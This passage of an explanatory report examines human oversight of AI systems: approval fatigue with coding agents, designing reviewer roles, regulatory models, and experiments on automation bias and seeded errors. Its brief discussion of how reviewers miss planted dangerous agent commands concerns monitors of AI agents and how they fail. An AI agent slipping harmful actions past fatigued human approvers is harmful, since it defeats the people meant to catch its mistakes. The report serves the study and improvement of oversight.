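One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs someone to keep track of many steps at once. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong or increase unjustified trust, and that no screen design can make up for an excessive workload.

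A third reply is that people should approve fewer things and choose them better. Mitchell and colleagues support much of this themselves, proposing limits within which an agent may act freely, automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and reviews of finished work instead of every small step. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise treat overseeing agents as more than approving requests, and distinguish auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering.

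Suppose a coding agent sends a developer 200 approval requests in an eight-hour day. Reading each one properly takes 30 seconds, or 100 minutes in total. At five seconds each, she finishes in about 17 minutes but hardly reads them. If the agent may read files and run tests without asking, perhaps 20 requests remain, and she can spend 50 seconds on each in the same 17 minutes.

This helps only if the dangerous requests are among those 20. If the filter sends her 80% of the dangerous requests and lets the rest run, she has to catch more than 17% of those she sees to do better overall than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. That seems achievable when she has ten times as long for each request. If the filter sends her only a fifth of them, she has to catch more than two-thirds of those she sees.

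A reviewer can check finished code all at once if nobody has merged it yet, because they can still reject it. But a command that deletes a customer database needs approval before it runs. A firm therefore has to sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone, as well as by how often they occur.

Fewer approvals would reduce fatigue but would not preserve skill. A developer who makes 20 decisions a day instead of 200 may think harder about each one, but she still gets little practice writing code. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

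## How a firm can define the human role, and what has been tested

A developer who approves 20 requests a day instead of 200 has time to read each one, but she still needs to know what to look for, what she may change and whom to call when something looks wrong. A firm can set this out in a written role description before anything fails.

The fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019 shows what can happen otherwise. The alarm system used no AI, but it depended on people in much the same way. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the system detected the fire and sent the word "fire" to the monitoring office without the exact location. The employee on duty was working unsupervised on his third day in the job. French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so he sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the attic of the building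 next door. The employee then rang his manager but could not get through at first. The fire brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the system detected the fire.

### What a written role must settle

Crootof and colleagues recommend starting with the purpose of the review, because nobody can measure whether a reviewer succeeds without knowing what she is there to do. They suggest that regulators could require firms to state this purpose, reward a well-argued statement with lighter scrutiny, and fine firms that refuse or mislead. Their most cynical example of a purpose is to serve as a "liability sponge", Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who takes the legal and moral blame. Few firms would put that in writing, so a firm required to state a purpose would need to find a better one and give the reviewer the means to achieve it.

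If the purpose is to reduce risk, the person needs four things, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*:

1. causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
2. epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy;
3. self-control, the ability to stay attentive, decide on an action and carry it out;
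4. fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

They consider the first three enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Their list also fills the gap in Silva Urdaneta's test of fault, because self-control includes sustained attention.

A firm can translate each condition into terms that a manager can check. Causal power means the authority to override a recommendation and the power to stop the system when it keeps making the same mistake. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An override that a supervisor routinely reverses would be another.

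Epistemic access requires information beyond the recommendation, since someone who sees only a score can do little except accept it. It also requires training in the rules for the decision and the program's known weaknesses. Self-control depends on time and caseload, which a firm has to set together. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 100 reviews take 1,000 minutes, or more than two working days.

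Intentions depend partly on incentives. Crootof and colleagues describe NarxCare, a score that American doctors consult before prescribing opioids and similar drugs. Its maker insists that it does not replace the doctor's judgement, but doctors who prescribe to patients with high scores risk prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags cancer patients, and the risk of prosecution gives doctors a strong reason not to correct it. A target like naviHealth's alleged 1% margin puts staff in a similar position. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work can encourage good intentions, although no screen design can remove a conflict of interest.

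So that other people can check the arrangement, the role definition should also state what the firm records, including what the reviewer saw and when, and name the person accountable for the whole process.

Meeting the four conditions does not guarantee good decisions. Even with a bonus for accuracy, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study sometimes rejected nearly perfect advice. A firm therefore needs to measure the results of the reviewer's decisions as well as put the reviewer's powers in writing.

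### Lessons from railways, reactors and medical devices

Crootof and colleagues argue that rules should cover the whole system of people and machines, and they take three examples from American safety law.

The most detailed rules are the railway regulator's, for systems that can stop a train automatically. Under these rules, designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, report what the system did and why, and use no more than seven colours in displays. They must also give the operator adequate warning before he or she has to act. Uber's test car, by contrast, warned its driver when it was probably too late to react.

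Railway companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so they can later check them against experience. An office could easily do the same. For example, a bank that expects its reviewers to catch half of a program's mistakes would record that figure and then check how many they actually catch.

The rules for nuclear reactors changed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which an instrument wrongly showed an open valve as closed. Applicants for certain construction permits must now show that their control rooms reflect the latest research on how people work with machines. The regulator explains this requirement in 563 pages of guidelines on displays, alarms and workstations.

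The rules for medical devices leave more to the maker. For some devices, the maker must show by testing that the intended users can operate them effectively, and the official guidance mentions conditions such as noise, poor light and moving vehicles. A bank could do the equivalent by testing a program with its own reviewers, at their normal caseload, before relying on them to catch the program's errors.

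Crootof and colleagues call these regimes successful, but their discussion gives no figures for accidents prevented. They also concede that such expensive regulation may be less justified where mistakes do not kill. Wrongful refusals are easier to miss than railway accidents, so an office needs deliberate checks to find and learn from them.

### How much of the decision depends on the reviewer

The definition of a role should also specify the points at which the program depends on the person. Chiodo and colleagues describe this using the oracle machine, a model from computability theory in which a program can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. In their model, the reviewer is the oracle. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different final results, and stopping the process does not count as a result.

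| Set-up | Real questions to the person | Term in computability theory | Example: planning a journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | Total function | The program gives one route, and the driver takes it or leaves it |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the final result | Many-one reduction | The driver picks one of several routes |
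| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | Turing reduction | The program asks who is travelling and when, and may end up suggesting the train |

Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial" in a mathematical sense that does not imply low stakes. They class Uber's test driver as a trivial monitor, although braking in time would probably have saved a life.

A fixed series of questions is mathematically close to endpoint action. Twenty yes-or-no questions amount to one choice among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets of answers. A person who can answer twenty questions could not manage a list that long, so the model has to be considered alongside practical causes of failure such as fatigue, poor screens and lack of training.

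They prefer involved interaction for serious decisions because the person can add knowledge early and notice problems before the end. A loan officer could tell the program that an applicant is on parental leave and let it recalculate. But they say this comes with an "unavoidable trade-off" between explainability and responsibility. When a person gives one answer at the end, an investigator can compare it with the program's proposal. In a long exchange, each answer changes the program's next question, which then influences the person's next answer. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 different paths. The reviewer may understand the process better while it is running, but an outsider finds it harder to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake.

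The word "unavoidable" is too strong, because the argument depends on equating prediction with explanation after the fact. Nobody can predict a chess game, but anyone with a list of the moves can look for the losing one. If a firm logs every question and answer, it can rerun the program with one answer changed. This test is imperfect, because the person might then have answered later questions differently, and a language model may not produce the same output twice. Attribution does become harder, but how much harder depends largely on the records. Requiring only one signature at the end has the opposite weakness, because the clerk is easy to identify even when the program or the caseload caused the error.

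Chiodo and colleagues oppose holding a reviewer solely liable unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. They mention British asbestos cases as a possible model for sharing liability. In these cases, nobody could tell which of several employers had exposed a worker to the fatal fibre. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for the disease involved so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the employers. A bank and its software provider could share the cost of an untraceable error in a similar way, but there is no obvious equivalent to years of exposure by which to divide it.

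### A named manager: the British regime in finance

British financial rules avoid part of this problem by making clear in advance which manager is responsible for which area. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for decisions that had passed through many committees. The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The regulator approves each senior manager, whose duties are listed in a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must first prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

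In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. A bank that buys a scoring program from another company has a comparable duty to supervise that company.

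The main benefit for human review is that the named person controls things a reviewer does not, such as staffing, targets and the choice of software. Because the legal test is whether a manager took reasonable steps, managers have a reason to check whether reviewers have enough time and catch mistakes. The regime's conduct rules also apply to most other staff, so reviewers still have a duty to take care.

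No experiment shows that reviewers under a named manager make better decisions, and the regime was not designed to test human review. Managers may also respond to the regime by collecting paperwork to prove they took reasonable steps, and fining a manager does not compensate the customer.

### Whether reviewers feel responsible

A person can be formally responsible for a decision without feeling responsible for it. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They had advice from an aggressive AI system in some rounds, from a cautious one in others, and no advice in the rest. The advice influenced their decisions, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either system than without one.

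Having less control may sometimes justify such a feeling. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash, than people who had a choice. Such overseers could do little to prevent the crash, and telling them that they are responsible would not change that.

Delegating a task can also make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they gave a machine a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. They could profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie. The participants were delegating a task, not reviewing a machine's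 decisions, but a manager who gives a program a vague goal such as "reduce costs" is in a similar position.

### Tests of ways to improve review

#### Making reviewers accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 181 students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. Students held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have this effect. A bank that holds its reviewers accountable for minutes per file may therefore get faster work without better checking.

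The result may not fully apply to professionals. In an earlier simulator study of 25 airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no clear benefit from telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

#### Judging before seeing the advice

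*To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's answer. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants gave their own answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that showed the advice and an explanation straight away.

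Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a firm that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the most effective version. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't. The main result pools all three designs, so it is weaker evidence for judging first on its own. Judging first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds.

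#### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations often fail to stop people from following wrong AI advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues argue that many explanations fail because they take as much work to check as the task itself. They ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made the AI's answer to a hard maze much easier to check, and also when a right answer earned more money.

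A useful explanation for a loan officer would therefore point to something she can verify, such as the payslip from which the program took an income of zero. A list of the factors that influenced the score may not help her discover that one of them is wrong. Explanations may help less where the right decision is disputed than they do with mazes, which have a single answer that anyone can confirm by tracing the route.

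#### The effort of making a correction

The annotation experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. The researchers measured performance on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

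People who had to enter the correct figure changed fewer of both the wrong and the right suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this advantage disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A form that makes overrides harder may therefore reduce both *d*, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and *f*, the share of right ones. This could raise accuracy if the algorithm is usually right. A firm has to measure both shares before deciding whether to make overrides easier.

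A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no difference. The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes and garbled figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for counting emissions. More motivation would not have helped someone who did not understand those rules.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, but firms cannot safely conclude from this that they should hire sceptics. More than half of the suggestions in the study were wrong, which favoured sceptics, and sceptics also changed more of the correct ones. With a program that is right 90% of the time, they might do worse than people who trust it.

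#### Training and experience

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Everyone classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the others 9.0%. The estimates rise to 8.3% and 18.2% when only rounds with wrong advice are counted and other differences are adjusted for.

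The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been tested extensively than when they learned it was still being tested. The other group changed theirs about equally often in both cases. This suggests that a firm should tell its reviewers how thoroughly it has tested a program and teach them what that means.

The study does not prove that training caused the difference. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets took part. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds. The public scored 52%, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have less reason to defend their answers. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but this may not remove the whole effect of the difference in skill.

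The cadets' training did not seem to reduce algorithm aversion, which the researchers put at about 45% in both groups. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

#### Seeding errors

A firm can also plant wrong recommendations among the real ones. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener about the test. This measures how many threats screeners catch and may also keep them alert. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in 2005 that people searching baggage-like images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

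In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that several remedies failed, but that short practice periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved performance. The improvement lasted through periods in which targets were rare. In an experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to failures of an automated aid during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

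The evidence comes from visual search tasks and simulated control rooms, and there seems to be no long trial with people who review loans or claims. Anthropic used planted commands to measure how many people caught a danger, but did not test whether repeated planting made them more careful. Seeded errors are therefore better established as a way to measure review than to improve it.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

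All these measures assume that human review is worth repairing. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), which surveys 41 policy documents. Crootof and colleagues took their figure of more than forty American policies from this survey, but its documents come from around the world and include proposed laws and official guidance as well as laws in force. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The others either stress that people should keep their discretion or require meaningful human input.

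Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, the presence of a person makes a faulty or unjust algorithm seem acceptable, so agencies can adopt it with a false sense of security. When it causes harm, they and the vendor can shift the blame to a junior employee.

His alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then examine this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy.

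One reply is that the evidence on human review is mixed. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which people did catch automated errors, and to designs that use people more selectively. In one such design, the program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the program uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose from all possible answers.

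An unreliable reviewer can still be useful, as the lower error rate among Michigan's reviewed fraud accusations suggests. But this example also supports Green, since a system should not be used if 44% of its accusations are wrong even after review.

Institutional oversight also has limits. A committee that approves a length-of-stay program cannot know that one patient is allergic to pain medicine, and a test before adoption is weak evidence of how attentive reviewers will be in the third year. Green does not propose abandoning human review, so a firm can combine it with institutional oversight by approving a program only with evidence about its reviewers and then repeating the measurements.

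His proposal is harder to apply to a private firm, because no public body has to approve its choice of software. An internal committee is a weaker substitute. UnitedHealth had an AI review board, but that did not settle whether nH Predict was replacing doctors. A firm that wants outsiders to trust its human review could publish the results or let an independent auditor check them.

### A sample role for a credit-limit reviewer

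Karin, an invented employee, reviews requests for higher credit-card limits at a bank. A program recommends granting or refusing each request, and it is right 90% of the time. A recommendation counts as right if two senior analysts, who read the full file but don't see the recommendation, agree that the bank's lending policy requires that answer. The bank can't judge recommendations by repayment because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

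| What the role settles | What Karin's role says |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct wrong recommendations, especially refusals that overlook something in the file |
| Authority | Karin can grant or refuse any request up to €15,000. A second reviewer with the same freedom decides larger ones |
| Information | She sees income records, account history and the customer's explanation as well as the recommendation |
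| Caseload and time | 39 requests a day at ten minutes each, which leaves 50 of her 440 working minutes for difficult cases. If more requests arrive, customers wait or the bank adds staff |
| Training | She practises on old cases with many wrong recommendations and immediate feedback, before starting and once a quarter |
| Incentives | The bank sets no target for speed or agreement, and does not penalise her for a single bad loan |
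| Records | The log shows the program's version, the recommendation, what she opened, her decision and a short reason, whether or not she agrees |
| Power to stop | After three similar mistakes in a day, she can hold all refusals of that kind. Only the named manager can release them |
| Named person | The head of consumer lending, who sets the caseload, receives the results and answers for the arrangement |
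| Thresholds | She overrides at least 60% of wrong recommendations (*d*) and at most 4% of right ones (*f*) |

Of the 39 requests, 34 are ordinary cases. In another three, Karin decides before the recommendation appears, which keeps her in practice and shows how well she decides alone. The remaining two are seeded errors, which are old applications with a known answer and a wrong recommendation. Karin knows that the bank includes these cases but not which ones they are, and no customer receives a letter about them.

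By the accuracy formula, *d*/*f* must exceed 9 for a program that is right 90% of the time. Karin's thresholds give a ratio of 15. In a quarter with 60 working days, she handles 2,040 ordinary cases, of which the program gets 204 wrong. If she exactly meets both thresholds, she corrects about 122 of these errors and adds about 73, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92.4%.

The analysts find *f* by re-examining all of her overrides, about 195 in the quarter, and counting those that replaced a correct recommendation. Each override takes ten minutes to re-examine, so each analyst spends about 33 hours on this. The bank finds *d* by counting how many of the 120 seeded errors she caught. If she caught 72, or 60%, the usual margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Even if her true *d* were only 51% and her true *f* 4.9%, the ratio of *d* to *f* would be above 10.

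Seeded errors may be easier to spot than the program's new mistakes, so the analysts also check 200 ordinary recommendations that Karin accepted. If she catches 60% of the program's own errors, about nine of the 200 should be wrong, compared with about 15 if she catches only 30%. One quarter's sample is too small to distinguish these rates reliably, but combining several quarters, or the results of a whole team, would provide enough data.

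The thresholds have to change with the program's accuracy. If the program becomes right 95% of the time, the required ratio rises to 19, and Karin's ratio of 15 is no longer enough. She would have to keep overriding 60% of the wrong recommendations while cutting her overrides of right ones to about 3%. She would also see fewer real errors, so seeded ones would make up a larger share of the errors she sees.

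If Karin misses a threshold, the head of consumer lending first checks whether she had the ten minutes, the documents and the training that the role promises. If the whole team keeps missing it even with all three, the bank should stop describing the review as a safeguard against errors. It could then automate the decisions openly where the law allows, and assign the reviewers to customers who appeal.
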